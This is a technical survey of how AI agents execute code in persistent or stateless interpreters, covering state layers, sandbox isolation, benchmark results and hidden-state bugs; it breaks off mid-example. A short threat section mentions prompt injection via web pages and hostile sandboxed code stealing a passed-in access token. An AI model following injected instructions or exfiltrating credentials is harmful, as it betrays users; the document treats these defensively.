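# Reproducibility and isolation of stateful code execution for AI agents

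## How AI agents run code and where state is kept

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task by taking actions and observing the results. Many agents act mainly by writing and running code, usually in Python. For example, an agent might load a spreadsheet, look at the first rows, repair a column and fit a curve, deciding what to write next after each piece of code runs. Reproducibility concerns whether someone else could rerun the work and get the same answer. Isolation concerns what the code could access or change while it ran. Both depend on details of the environment that seldom appear in the finished code. Much of the difficulty comes from state, which is whatever earlier steps left behind that later steps can use.

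### The agent loop

*Evaluating Agents Across Runtime Contracts* (May, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual loop, called CodeAct. The model writes a block of Python. An interpreter, a running program that holds the variables the code creates, executes the block and any tool calls inside it. The model then receives the printed output or error message and writes the next block. The harness, a layer of ordinary software between the model and the interpreter, extracts the code from the model's reply, passes it to the interpreter, formats the output and enforces limits such as a maximum number of turns. *PLANARIAN* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the same arrangement for agents that also call remote services, in which the harness sends the model its instructions, its earlier actions and their results on each turn.

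The harness has to resend all this because the model keeps nothing between calls. *Quine* (Ke, 2026) builds an agent runtime around that fact and puts the full context into every request. The model's only information about a session is therefore the transcript, the ordered record of messages, code, outputs and errors. The interpreter may hold everything the code created, whether or not it was printed. For example, if a step loads a million rows and prints five, the interpreter holds all the rows but the transcript contains only the five that were printed.

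Whether those rows are still there at the next step depends on the runtime. Cloudflare's *Code interpreter*, a reference page from the internet-infrastructure company, has an example short enough to show the difference:

```
Step 1:   import math; radius = 5
Step 2:   math.pi * radius ** 2
```

Under a persistent runtime, variables made in one step still exist in the next, and step 2 returns 78.53981633974483. Under a stateless runtime, every step starts with no variables. Step 2 then stops with an error at `math`, because the import is lost, as is the radius. The agent has to send both lines again or have saved the number to a file. May and colleagues point out that a stateless runtime resets the Python variables but not the task, so the tools and whatever the agent has already done with them remain in place. Agents can often finish the same job with either runtime, but the number of tokens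 they use differs, and sometimes the quality of the result does too.

### The layers of execution state

Variables are the most visible part of execution state, but it also includes everything else that a later step can read or be affected by.

Besides variables, the interpreter's process holds other state: imported modules, the position of the random-number generator, the working directory, environment settings and any threads still running in the background. This state can survive a reset that clears the variables. Suppose a harness tries to make its runtime stateless in the simplest way, by giving each step an empty set of names inside the same Python process. The name `random` disappears, but Python keeps the module in a cache, so when the next step imports it again, the generator continues from where the previous step left it. Similarly, if an earlier step changed the working directory,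 a later step that opens `data.csv` looks for it in the new directory.

Ke sorts the state of an ordinary process by lifetime. Memory is lost when the process exits, child processes inherit copies of its environment variables, and the filesystem persists, open by default to every process with permission to use it. Installed packages are stored there, so they persist too.

Outside services such as databases, mailboxes and payment systems keep their state on somebody else's machine. Guo and colleagues describe an agent that corrects records in a remote database and writes a local report of the corrections. If the user restores the local files to their earlier state, the corrections remain in the database, so the files and the database no longer match. Restoring files also doesn't restore the programs that were using them.

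How much state a reset erases depends on what it replaces. The table assumes that nobody saves or copies anything before the reset. In the table, a container is a group of processes with its own view of the filesystem, which starts from a stored template called an image.

| Layer | Variable reset | Process restart | New container | New machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variables and functions | Gone | Gone | Gone | Gone |
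| Imported modules, random-number generator, working directory, threads | Survive | Gone | Gone | Gone |
| Separate background processes, such as a local web server | Survive | Usually survive | Gone | Gone |
| Files and packages added inside the container | Survive | Survive | Gone | Gone |
| Files on the host's disk that the container can reach | Survive | Survive | Survive | Gone |
| Network storage and outside services | Survive | Survive | Survive | Survive |

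Packages that belong to the image come back with every new container; packages that the agent installed do not.

Commercial services differ in when a container ends and what they preserve after a pause. Cloudflare's *Sandbox lifecycle*, which covers the 0.x releases of the company's sandbox library, gives a default idle timeout of ten minutes. The container then stops, its files, processes and variables are lost, and the next request under the same identifier gets a fresh container. OpenAI's *Code Interpreter* discards a container after 20 minutes without use, and neither its files nor the Python objects in its memory can be recovered. Anthropic's *Code execution tool* checkpoints a container after about five idle minutes, saving a copy from which work can resume, and a request within 30 days of the container's creation restores it. Daytona, another sandbox provider, distinguishes pausing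 a sandbox, which can preserve its memory, from stopping it, which always clears the memory.

### One step as a function

A small model makes these distinctions easier to hold on to. Let c_i be the code of step i and s_i the execution state from which it starts. Let e_i stand for everything that enters from outside while the step runs: clock readings, network replies, fresh random numbers from the operating system, and the order in which the machine happens to schedule competing threads. The step yields an output o_i and a new state s_(i+1):

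```
(o_i, s_(i+1)) = F(c_i, s_i, e_i)
```

F is the interpreter and the software and hardware under it. In a persistent runtime, the next step starts from s_(i+1) unchanged. Each column of the table represents a function r that deletes some of the layers before the next step, which then starts from r(s_(i+1)).

*Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a model of the same form to study what happens when an agent returns to a saved state. Its basic unit is an event, which pairs an operation with the nondeterministic factors that determine its outcome and moves one component of the system from one state to the next. Those factors include the language model's sampling. In the formula above, c_i already contains the result of that sampling. Once the code is in the transcript, how the model came to write it does not affect how it runs. Wu and colleagues also represent the outside world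 as a separate term, because restoring an agent does not undo changes to a mailbox or reverse a payment.

Data in an outside service can fall under both s_i and e_i. Rows the agent wrote to a database belong to s_i, since later steps build on them. Changes other people make to the database in the meantime count as e_i.

Randomness can also belong to either s_i or e_i. A generator that starts from a known seed is deterministic, and its current position is part of s_i, whereas a new seed drawn from the operating system is part of e_i. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) reports an experiment with snapshots that omitted the generator's position. The experiment took 24 states of a test environment in which tools fail at random, restored each state five times from snapshots with identical fingerprints, and ran a fixed program from there, with no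 language model involved. With a tool failure rate of 5%, the five copies disagreed in 17 of the 24 states; at 20%, they disagreed in 22. Saving the position of the random stream and restoring it before each continuation eliminated every disagreement. This shows that the random stream accounted for the divergence in this test, but it does not prove that the snapshots contained everything else.

### Reproducible, auditable, isolated

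Applying the formula repeatedly shows that the output of step n depends on the starting state s_1, all the code from c_1 to c_n, and all the outside inputs from e_1 to e_n. A result is reproducible if someone can supply all of these again, or close enough equivalents, and get the same output.

*Proof of Execution* (2026) proves by induction that replaying an agent's recorded actions yields the same final result and the same lasting changes to state, provided that the record is complete and valid, the interpreter is deterministic and there is no hidden input. At each step, equal states and equal inputs give equal next states. These conditions are hard to meet. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) lists model outputs, clock readings, random choices and external calls as things that can't be assumed to be the same on a second execution. A replay has to use their recorded values or accept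 that it may diverge. Even a perfect replay establishes only that the computation is consistent with its recorded inputs, and the outside world may have changed since they were recorded.

Two runs can also produce the same outputs up to some step and still diverge in state afterwards. In *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, Liu and Lu (2026) rebuilt one failed run in two ways in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps for testing agents. The printed outputs, the database rows and the benchmark's verdict all matched. Liu and Lu then made an identical password-reset request in each copy. The responses matched, but the rows that the request wrote did not, because the two random-number generators were at different positions. Setting both generators to the same seed before the request removed the difference. Anyone who claims reproducibility therefore needs to specify whether the claim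 covers outputs alone or state as well, and, where chance plays a part, whether it covers the exact outcome or only the distribution of outcomes.

A computation is auditable if an outsider can establish from its record which code ran, what it returned, and which parts of s_i and e_i the result depended on. It can be auditable even if nobody can run it again. For example, the records of the experiments in *Pollard* (2026), a system for controlling and replaying agents, include software versions, model identifiers, request settings and why runs ended, and a reader can check every reported total against them. But the runs used models hosted by outside companies, so repeating them would be a new experiment with new random draws.

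According to *Agentic Scientific Simulation* (2026), reproducing a simulation that an agent has built requires the generated code, all its parameters and the exact versions of the simulator and its dependencies. Understanding why the agent built it that way requires a different, broader record: the prompts, the documentation it retrieved, its logged assumptions and its rounds of repair. Without that record, someone can reproduce the result and still not know why the agent chose a particular boundary condition.

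Isolation is a constraint on F. An environment isolates code if, whatever code c_i contains, the step can read and change only an allowed set of things. Code that happens to leave the host's files alone isn't necessarily isolated, because the environment might have let it change them. A sandbox is an environment that enforces such a limit, using mechanisms that range from system-call filters to virtual machines. The choice of the allowed set matters as much as the mechanism because, as Cloudflare's *Start a sandbox and run untrusted or generated code* warns, code in a sandbox can use everything the developer puts there. Hugging Face, the company behind the agent library smolagents, gives an example in its guide *Secure code execution*. The sample code starts a container with tight limits on memory and privileges, but passes in an access token and leaves the network on. Hostile code in that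 container could not easily damage the host, but it could read the token and send it away.

Isolation does not make code execution reproducible. In an example from Anthropic's documentation, one request writes a random number to a file and a second request squares the number. The container is isolated from its host and has no internet access, but repeating both requests in another container will almost certainly produce a different square.

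### Four combinations of persistence and isolation

Persistence describes which parts of s_(i+1) reach the next step, and isolation describes what c_i can access. Neither property guarantees the other, and working systems exist with both, with only one, and with neither. Vendors tend to sell the two together, as the headline of InfoQ's *Cloudflare Sandboxes Reach General Availability, Giving AI Agents Persistent Isolated Environments* (2026) suggests.

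Anthropic's code execution tool can provide either a stateless or a persistent environment, and both are equally isolated. By default, each request runs in a new container, cut off from the internet and its host, and no state carries over between requests. If the developer sends back the identifier of an earlier container, its files are still there. In the tool's 2026 versions, the interpreter's variables also persist if the developer has enabled programmatic tool calling, which lets code in the sandbox call other tools.

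Hugging Face's *Python code executors* states that the local executor in smolagents keeps state between executions but "is not a security sandbox". The executor runs code one operation at a time, blocks imports that the developer has not approved and stops infinite loops. But it runs in the developer's own environment, without isolation, and Hugging Face notes that an agent allowed to use an image library could fill the disk with thousands of images.

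Ke's Quine is stateless but does not isolate files. It runs shell commands as ordinary operating-system processes, so a Python script in one command leaves no variables for a script in the next. Separate processes cannot read each other's memory, but they share the filesystem unless someone configures them otherwise. If one script deletes a folder, the folder will be missing when the next script runs.

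### Who may be untrusted

The threats a sandbox must withstand depend on who or what can influence the code. Users influence it through their instructions. Hugging Face warns that members of the public may misuse an agent open to them, and Willison (2026) quotes the technology chief of the sandbox provider Modal on a customer whose unauthenticated endpoint let anyone on the internet run code in its sandboxes, although Modal's isolation held. The model can also produce harmful code, either by mistake or because someone has tampered with it. Data that the agent reads can influence the code too. For example, a web page may contain instructions that the model follows as if they came from its user, an attack known as prompt injection. The resulting c_i can be hostile even when both the user and the model are well-meaning.

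Packages work differently, because their code runs without appearing in c_i. The transcript shows only the `import` statement, but the package's code runs with the same access as the agent's own. Anthropic prevents new packages from being installed by giving its containers no internet access and offering only pre-installed libraries. Hugging Face recommends using few dependencies at fixed versions, and notes that even Python's seemingly harmless `random` module can be used to reach operating system commands.

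Data returned from a sandbox can also be unsafe. Python programs often exchange objects in a format called pickle, and loading a pickled object can execute arbitrary code on the receiving side. The remote executors in smolagents therefore accept only JSON data unless the developer chooses to trust the sandbox.

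## What agents gain from a persistent interpreter

A persistent interpreter lets an agent keep results in variables as well as in the transcript. The harness resends the transcript on every turn, and providers charge for each token (a word or part of a word), so keeping results there is expensive. They also use up some of the limited amount of text a model can take in at once. A variable takes up only memory, and the model can use it by writing its name.

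Suppose an agent is looking for late deliveries in a shop's order records:

```
Step 1:   orders = fetch_orders(2025)          # 300 calls to the shop's service
          late = orders[orders.delay > 30]     # error: no column called "delay"
Step 2:   late = orders[orders.delay_days > 30]
          print(len(late))
```

Step 1 fails on its second line, after the first line has finished. Under a persistent runtime, `orders` still exists, so step 2 only has to correct the column name, and the transcript grows by an error message and one number. Under a stateless runtime, step 2 also fails because `orders` no longer exists. The agent must then repeat the 300 calls, unless step 1 saved the records to a file before it failed.

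A persistent interpreter saves more work when each step builds on several earlier ones. *Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation* (Sengupta, Marini and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which one agent proposes hypotheses about a dataset and another tests them with a code interpreter. In one case it studied which replies change people's minds on a Reddit debating forum. It computed how long each reply took to arrive, sorted the times into nine windows, picked out the first reply to each post, ranked the rest, and added 12 measures of writing quality. First replies succeeded 19.9% of the time and later ones 9.5%, and early replies kept their advantage through all the checks. Several of these tests use columns computed in earlier ones. Other columns come from a language model that reads every text, for example to judge whether a reply cites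 evidence. This is the most expensive part of the process, and an agent that lost those columns between steps would have to pay to generate them again.

Sengupta and colleagues also found that allowing one test per hypothesis instead of four reduced the number of statistically significant findings about news headlines from 18 to 8. This difference reflects the benefit of seeing a result and trying again, which an agent can do even in a stateless runtime if it saves or recomputes what it needs.

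### CaveAgent: data in the interpreter, summaries in the transcript

Ran, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *CaveAgent*, build a whole agent framework around the division between transcript and variables. They describe an agent as two streams that advance together:

```
h_t = LLM(x_t, h_(t-1))        what the model has in its context
S_t = Exec(c_t, S_(t-1))       what the interpreter holds
```

Here x_t is the new request or observation at turn t, h_t is the history available to the model, c_t is the code the model writes, and S_t is the set of variables, functions and imported modules in an interactive Python shell. Only h_t uses the model's context, while S_t can grow as large as the machine's memory allows.

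A developer first places objects in the interpreter, such as a table of share prices. CaveAgent puts the table's name, type and description in the prompt, but none of its rows. To inspect the rows, the model has to write code that prints some of them, such as `print(df.head())`. If the output exceeds a length limit, the model receives an error message with advice to print a summary instead. At the end, the surrounding program can take the finished table or chart data out of the interpreter as a Python object, without reconstructing it from the model's text.

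Files could do part of this job. Ran and colleagues prefer variables because they keep their type and methods, need no code for saving and loading, and can hold things that have no file form, such as an open database connection. They concede that files are better for data too large for memory and for work that must survive a restart. For comparison, they gave another agent only a command line and told it to save its results to disk. With the model DeepSeek-V3.2, it succeeded on 98% of the test, close to CaveAgent's 100%, but used 1.73 million tokens, compared with CaveAgent's 504,000.

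Much of that difference has little to do with where the data was stored. Ran and colleagues broke down token use for one group of tasks with another model, Gemini 3 Pro. The file-based agent had about 2,400 tokens of instructions on every call, largely to explain how to save and load data, while CaveAgent had 580. The rest of the file-based agent's transcript was shorter than the rest of CaveAgent's, so shorter instructions might have closed much of the gap. Each figure comes from a single run.

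The paper's most striking results come from 30 tasks on five years of Apple and Google share prices. CaveAgent answered all the data queries correctly using 123,000 tokens, while a CodeAct-style version answered 80% correctly using 250,000. On tasks that called for a chart, CaveAgent scored 90% and the CodeAct-style version scored 40%. Both versions kept their variables between turns, so persistence doesn't explain these gains. The experiment instead shows the value of being able to place objects in the interpreter and take them out again. The CodeAct-style version couldn't do this, so it had to pass large amounts of data through printed text. Ran and colleagues leave the comparison of a persistent interpreter with a temporary one to future work.

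The larger comparison tested CaveAgent against agents that made structured tool calls and wrote no code. On Tau²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service conversations, CaveAgent had the higher average in 11 of 12 combinations of model and task type. The largest gain was on retail tasks, where Qwen3-Coder, a model with 30 billion parameters, rose from 41.2% to 54.7%. Because CaveAgent differed from the other agents in both writing code and keeping state, the gain could come from either or both. Several of the smaller gains are also within the variation between runs.

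A persistent interpreter also doesn't ensure that the agent stores the right values, and it preserves wrong values as well as correct ones. Ran and colleagues gave CaveAgent 80 turns of instructions about household devices and a bank account, in conversations where each request built on the ones before. After each turn, they inspected the variables directly. CaveAgent got every turn right with DeepSeek-V3.2 and 81.3% of turns right with Qwen3-Coder.

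### I-PTC: separating persistence from code

A fairer test compares two code-writing agents, only one of which keeps its variables. *I-PTC* (Mao, Cao and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to this. It compares three interfaces on 240 tasks such as scheduling meetings, planning routes and spreading a grocery order across several shops. Half of the 100 main tasks need 51 or more calls to simulated services. Another 70 tasks add a follow-up question, and in the last 70 a service fails once and then recovers. A program checks only the final answer and, where relevant, the final state of the services.

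With the first interface, the model makes structured tool calls, and each result goes into the transcript. With the second, the model writes programs that call the tools, and each program starts in a fresh sandbox. The third, interactive programmatic tool calling (I-PTC), runs code one statement at a time in a persistent interpreter, so if a statement fails partway through a block, the results of the earlier statements are kept.

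The table gives the share of tasks solved with four of the ten models, averaged over three runs, and the number of tokens per task.

| Model | Single tool calls | Code, fresh sandbox | I-PTC | Tokens, fresh sandbox | Tokens, I-PTC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 18.6% | 71.5% | 80.0% | 60,000 | 48,000 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.9% | 82.8% | 82.9% | 95,000 | 65,000 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 61.8% | 84.2% | 82.9% | 184,000 | 85,000 |
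| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 54.0% | 83.9% | 80.6% | 218,000 | 112,000 |

Moving from single tool calls to code made the largest difference for all four models. Moving from there to I-PTC raised GPT 5.4's score by 8.5 points, left Gemini 3.1 Pro's unchanged and slightly lowered the scores of the two Claude models. The drop for Opus is within the variation between runs, but the drop for Sonnet exceeds it. Mao and colleagues suggest that some strong models can already write a complete program that works the first time, as long as their assumptions about the tools are correct. Token use fell for all ten models.

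I-PTC differs from the fresh sandbox in two other ways. In the fresh sandbox, the prompt contains a full description of every tool, while I-PTC lists only the names of the services and the agent looks up a description by typing `??` after a name. In I-PTC, another agent also turns the errors into short notes after every ten tasks and adds them to the tool descriptions.

Mao and colleagues therefore ran an ablation, an experiment that adds or removes one component at a time. These are the results for GPT-5.4 mini:

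| Added to the runtime | Solved, stateless | Solved, persistent | Tokens, stateless | Tokens, persistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 59.1% | 61.3% | 72,000 | 129,000 |
| Tool lookup | 65.8% | 68.1% | 40,000 | 44,000 |
| Tool notes | 57.2% | 62.9% | 63,000 | 124,000 |
| Both | 64.7% | 68.0% | 44,000 | 45,000 |

Persistence raised the score in every row and in all four configurations with a second model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The eight gains ranged from 0.6 to 5.7 points, and several are within the variation between runs. In a separate comparison of eight sizes of the open model Qwen3.5, with neither of the other additions, persistence changed the score by −0.8 to +3.3 points. So persistence alone probably improves scores on these tasks, but only slightly.

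The token savings came from tool lookup. Persistence alone raised GPT-5.4 mini's token use from 72,000 to 129,000, counting text again each time the harness resent it. When Mao and colleagues counted each piece of text only once, the two runtimes were almost level, at 24,000 and 25,700 tokens. Persistence probably adds tokens because an agent with a persistent interpreter works in more, smaller steps, and the harness resends the long tool descriptions with each one. Tool lookup removes most of those descriptions, and therefore most of the extra tokens.

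Persistence alone reduced repeated work outside the model, cutting calls to the simulated services by 19% for GPT-5.4, 26% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and 40% for GPT-5.4 mini. The reduction was clearest on the follow-up question, which GPT-5.4 answered with an average of 8 calls using the complete I-PTC system and about 31 using a fresh sandbox. I-PTC needed fewer calls because the data from the first question was still in its variables. Fewer calls could matter more than a few points of accuracy when calls are slow, cost money or run into rate limits.

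Smaller steps can also prevent a time-consuming mistake. In one run with GPT-5.4 mini on the main tasks, agents with a fresh sandbox spent 38.7% of their total time executing code, compared with 0.2% for I-PTC. In a few programs, the model wrote slow brute-force searches before it had seen any intermediate results. The persistent interpreter added little overhead. A typical code block ran in under ten milliseconds, and the variables never took up more than half a megabyte. CaveAgent's tables could use far more memory, since usage grows with the amount of data the agent keeps.

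To test whether agents used variables from earlier steps, Mao and colleagues took each block of code that GPT-5.4 had written and reran it in an empty interpreter. Of these blocks, 61% failed because a variable, import or function was missing, which shows that the agents were building on earlier steps. It also means that most of the blocks can't reproduce their results on their own. Mao and colleagues expect hidden state to cause agents less trouble than it causes people, because an agent's history is linear. They also warn that stale variables could become a problem in longer sessions, though their own follow-up tasks have only two turns.

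A stateless runtime can also score well with a different setup. GPT-5.4 mini solved 74.2% of the tasks in OpenAI's Codex, a coding agent with a mode that runs each program in a fresh sandbox. I-PTC solved 73.6% in a matching run without the tool notes. However, Codex used more than seven times as many tokens and, unlike the I-PTC setup, let the model reason before answering. A high score therefore doesn't require persistence, but these runs don't isolate the effect of the runtime.

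### Training under one runtime and running under another

An agent can come to depend on persistence. May and colleagues trained agents under one runtime and then ran them under the other to see how much of their skill carried over. In the main task, an agent is given 40 to 65 items whose weight, value and class are hidden. It inspects items with a tool and picks the most valuable set it can within a weight limit. Only 4 of 26 classes are allowed, and the agent learns which by trying to take items. The score is the value of the agent's set divided by the value of the best possible set.

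A teacher model, Gemini 3 Flash, solved the same 1,000 training problems under both runtimes. May and colleagues trained one version of Qwen3-8B on each set of recordings, then tested both versions under both runtimes on the same 25 new problems. They also varied how many tool calls one block of code could make. A limit of 80 is enough to inspect every item in a single loop, but a limit of 25 cuts the loop short.

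| Trained under | Run under | Score, 80 calls | Score, 25 calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persistent | Persistent | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| Persistent | Stateless | 0.61 | 0.07 |
| Stateless | Persistent | 0.23 | 0.12 |
| Stateless | Stateless | 0.51 | 0.26 |

With 80 calls, removing persistence from the agent trained with it lowered the score from 0.77 to 0.61 and raised token use from 37,000 to 162,000 per problem. The size of the drop in score is uncertain, because its 95% interval is 0.00 to 0.32 and the drop was only 0.08 in a second run of the same agents. With 25 calls, the agent still did well when its variables persisted but almost always failed when they didn't.

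In the transcripts, the agent begins by listing the items and inspecting them in a single loop, storing the answers in a variable. After 25 calls the runtime stops the loop. If the variables persist, the agent continues from there in its next block of code. If they don't, it lists the items again and inspects the same ones until the limit stops it at about the same place. Without persistence, the agent repeated this until it ran out of turns in 23 of the 25 problems. On average it made 681 inspections but reached only 25.7 different items. Repeat inspections did not count against the task's own budget, but each one counted towards the limit of 25. Raising the maximum from 40 turns to 160, with extra time, did not help.

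The items the agent had inspected already contained a set worth 71% of the best possible value, so seeing too few items was not its only problem. It used so many calls inspecting the same items again that it had few left for working out which classes were allowed and taking the items. As a result, it obtained only 9% of that set's value.

May and colleagues also tested a third runtime that silently preserved variables, but only when the limit had cut a block short. Errors about missing variables disappeared from the turns that followed an interruption, but the score rose only from 0.04 to 0.13. The fully persistent runtime scored 0.58 in the same batch of runs, so the change closed 17% of the gap, with a 95% interval from 1% to 36%.

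The agent had little reason to look for the surviving variables. Its instructions still described state as resetting after every step, its worked examples showed how to rebuild everything, and the status message listed no available variables. The runtime had also lost the agent's place in the loop. The variables could show which items the agent had already inspected, but it had to work out where to continue. It went back to the beginning after 76% of interruptions, as often as before.

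In another test, the status message named the variables that had survived. The agent started over after 31% of interruptions instead of 86%, but its score stayed at 0.08. Because the message contradicted the rest of the prompt, the test can't show how an agent would have behaved if it had consistent instructions or had been trained to resume. It does show that saving an agent's state doesn't ensure that the agent will use it.

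In the lower half of the table, the agent trained without persistence surprisingly did worse when it had a persistent interpreter, scoring 0.23 instead of 0.51 with 80 calls. Each runtime came with its own instructions and examples, so the experiment measures the combined effect of all three, not the effect of the variables alone. It also can't show which runtime is better for training, because the stateless recordings were 2.3 times as long as the persistent ones, and 117 of the 1,000 stateless recordings show signs of truncation, while none of the persistent ones do.

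The collapse under the tighter limit is well established for this task, and it appeared again when May and colleagues repeated the training with two other models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They did not detect the same effect in two other tasks, finding a way through a map and working out a hidden rule, with 16 problems each. In the rule task, the agent worked in short blocks that never reached the limit. Even so, at the limit of 80 calls, the agent trained with persistence scored 0.41 on that task without its variables and 0.69 with them. These results come from small models trained on one kind of recording, and larger general-purpose models may adapt better to a runtime that the prompt describes.

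### Restoring a missing result

In that experiment, a reset both removed information and led the agent to waste calls, so it is hard to tell how much harm the missing information did by itself. In *Dude, Where's My State?*, Mehrotra, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) isolate the effect of missing information with LACUNA, a system that generates multi-step tasks. Each step combines a new input with the results of earlier steps. Because LACUNA records which results each step needs, the experimenters can withhold one of those results and then restore it.

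They also define how much information an agent has to keep. Take all the histories that could have led up to step t, and group together those after which every possible continuation requires the same answers. If there are N_t groups, the agent's memory has to distinguish between them, which requires

```
EIR_t = log2(N_t) bits
```

The execution information requirement (EIR) is the amount of information an agent must keep from its earlier work to finish a task. For example, suppose an agent has explored a program to find a bug and now only has to name the file to edit and choose one of two date formats. If the exploration could have led to four different answers, two bits are enough, however many files the agent read. An agent with less storage than this can't succeed in every case, and even an agent with more can fail if it keeps the wrong information.

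In the main test, the model alternately stored and recalled labelled values. It could be asked for any of up to eight values, but the harness cleared the model's context at each step and supplied only the four most recent results. When the required value was missing, four models averaged 11.3% accuracy. Restoring the value raised this to 100%. Adding an irrelevant value of the same length instead lowered it to 0%, so the extra text in the prompt can't explain the improvement.

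A single missing result can also cause errors in later steps. In one 64-step run that added up earlier results, the model made 19 errors at steps where an input was missing and 26 at steps where it correctly added numbers that were already wrong. Having enough storage did not always prevent missing results. In a version of this task with room for all 16 results that a step might need, discarding the least recently used results scored 0.41, while keeping the last 16 scored 0.93.

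LACUNA's restoration test shows that information missing from the model's context causes errors, but not that a persistent interpreter would prevent them. A value stored in a variable does not help a model that has forgotten the variable exists, as May and colleagues showed with their silent runtime. But an agent that remembers only the variable names can write `a17 + a42` and get the right sum without having either number in its context. LACUNA's test did not allow for this.

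The paper's analysis of recomputation applies more directly to variables. If a result is missing, the agent may have to rebuild the results it depended on, and the ones before those. One set of tasks with many shared dependencies took 45 steps on average when every intermediate result could be reused. Without reuse, it would take about 11 billion steps, because shared results must be recomputed each time they are needed.

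Ordinary tasks may rarely be that demanding. Mehrotra and colleagues estimated how much information was needed in 3,592 runs of OpenHands, an open-source coding agent. Runs that needed more information failed more often, but the relationship was no longer statistically significant after adjusting for run length and task difficulty.

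## How hidden state changes results

Python raises an error as soon as code tries to use a missing variable. In the experiment by May and colleagues, agents trained with persistent variables but run without them hit such errors on an average of 3.8 turns per problem, even at the looser limit of 80 calls. The agents could at least see from each error what was wrong. Leftover state is harder to notice because the code usually runs and prints a plausible number.

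Hidden state is execution state that affects a result but does not appear in the code and outputs someone relies on. A step that failed along the way, for example, is hidden from someone who has only the agent's final script but visible to someone who has the whole transcript. A clean run, which executes the final code from start to end in a fresh environment with declared inputs, exposes many of these cases. If the clean run gives a different result, the final code and declared inputs don't fully explain the session's result.

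### Stale variables and old functions

A variable becomes stale when the values behind it change and nothing recalculates it:

```
Step 1:   rate = 0.20
Step 2:   tax = 1000 * rate
Step 3:   rate = 0.25                               # correction
Step 4:   print(f"Tax at {rate:.0%}: {tax:.0f}")    # Tax at 25%: 200
```

Python computed `tax` once, at the old rate. If the agent's final script has the corrected rate at the top, a clean run prints 250.

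Redefining a function has a similar effect, since results from the old version stay in memory:

```
Step 1:   def clean(name): return name.strip()
Step 2:   names = {clean(n) for n in ["Ann ", "ann"]}
Step 3:   def clean(name): return name.strip().lower()
Step 4:   print(len(names))                         # 2
```

A final script that contains only the new version of `clean` counts one name instead of two.

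Deleting a function from the code doesn't delete it from the interpreter either. *Are the Majority of Public Computational Notebooks Pathologically Non-Executable?* (Nguyen, Gill and Gulzar, 2025) describes a deep-learning tutorial written as a notebook, a document whose blocks of code, or cells, share one interpreter. One cell calls a function named `softmax`. According to the accompanying text, the notebook provides this function, but no cell defines it. The saved output is valid, so the author's session probably still held a definition that was no longer in the document. In a new interpreter the call fails, which at least makes the problem obvious.

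### A discount applied twice

Changing data in place is more dangerous, because running the same code again can change the data again. Suppose an agent has three prices and needs their total after a 10% cut:

```
Step 1:   prices = [100, 200, 300]

Step 2:   for i in range(3):
              prices[i] *= 0.9
          print(f"Total: {sum(prices):d}")          # ValueError

Step 3:   for i in range(3):
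              prices[i] *= 0.9
          print(f"Total: {sum(prices):.0f}")        # Total: 486
```

The format code `d` accepts only whole numbers, and multiplying by 0.9 has turned the prices into decimals. Step 2 therefore fails on its last line, after the loop has already cut all three prices. The agent corrects the format code and runs the whole step again, so the loop cuts the prices a second time.

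| After | Prices in memory | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 100, 200, 300 | None |
| Step 2 | 90, 180, 270 | Error |
| Step 3 | 81, 162, 243 | 486 |

The final code consists of steps 1 and 3. A clean run of it cuts the prices once and prints 540, the right answer. A replay reruns the code recorded in the transcript, including step 2, so it raises the same error, makes the same two cuts and prints 486. The session's result is therefore reproducible but wrong. If a replay tool skipped failed steps, it would print 540, which would look like a failure to reproduce the session.

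Each further failure would cut the total by another 10%, since k executions of the loop leave 600 × 0.9^k. The agent could have avoided all this by putting the reduced prices in a new list:

```
reduced = [p * 0.9 for p in prices]
print(f"Total: {sum(reduced):.0f}")                 # 540, however often it runs
```

*FlowBook* (Freund, Berger and colleagues, 2026) turns this into a general condition. For each cell, let R be the set of variables and table columns whose earlier values the cell reads, and W the set it writes. One requirement for safe rerunning is that R and W have nothing in common. The discount loop violates this requirement because `prices` is in both. The code `x = 0; x = x + 1` meets it because the code sets `x` before reading it, so `x` is not in R.

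In one example, a scientist working in an air-quality notebook multiplies sensor readings by a calibration factor of 1.8, then changes the factor to 1.85 and runs the cell again. The second run multiplies readings that were already scaled, so they end up 3.33 times their original size, and the chart moves well into the range that US regulators class as unhealthy. Redrawing the chart doesn't help, because the readings are wrong.

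A stateless runtime would have prevented the pricing error. Step 3 would have failed because `prices` was undefined, and the agent would have had to send the original list again. A stateless runtime would not have helped if step 2 had overwritten the original file with the reduced prices before failing.

Anyone who prints the list of three prices can spot the mistake. *CRANE-LLM* (Wang, Hernández López and colleagues, 2026) gives a simulated example from machine learning where printing the values would reveal much less. A cell updates a neural network's parameters and then crashes during validation because the input has the wrong shape. If the developer fixes the shape and reruns the cell, training continues from the already updated parameters. Jupyter, the most widely used notebook software, has no built-in way to undo the update, so the developer has to restart the kernel, the interpreter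 process behind the notebook, and rerun all the earlier cells.

Wang, Hernández López and colleagues cite an earlier finding that about 74% of real notebooks contain cells that could corrupt state in this way. They note that there are few direct measurements of how often this corruption actually happens.

### Modules, settings and random numbers

Some hidden state isn't in any variable that the agent created. Because Python caches imported modules, later changes to a module's file have no effect on the running interpreter:

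```
Step 1:   from pathlib import Path
          Path("rates.py").write_text("VAT = 0.2")
          import rates
Step 2:   Path("rates.py").write_text("VAT = 0.25")
          import rates
          print(rates.VAT)                          # 0.2
```

The file now contains the new rate, but the second `import` returns the cached module. A new interpreter started from the corrected file prints 0.25. An agent that edits its own helper files can easily test the old version of its code without realising it. Calling `importlib.reload(rates)` makes Python read the file again, but values the agent has already copied out of the module don't change.

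Libraries also have settings that apply to the whole process. Here an agent rounds the numbers in one table to make it easier to read:

```
Step 1:   import pandas as pd
          pd.options.display.float_format = "{:.0f}".format
Step 9:   print(pd.Series([0.4, 0.6]))              # prints 0 and 1
```

The data is still correct at step 9, but the model receives only the printed output. If the numbers are growth rates, the model may treat one of them as zero and base its next steps on that.

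The position of a random-number generator can change a result even when the agent has set a seed:

```
Step 1:   import random
          random.seed(7)
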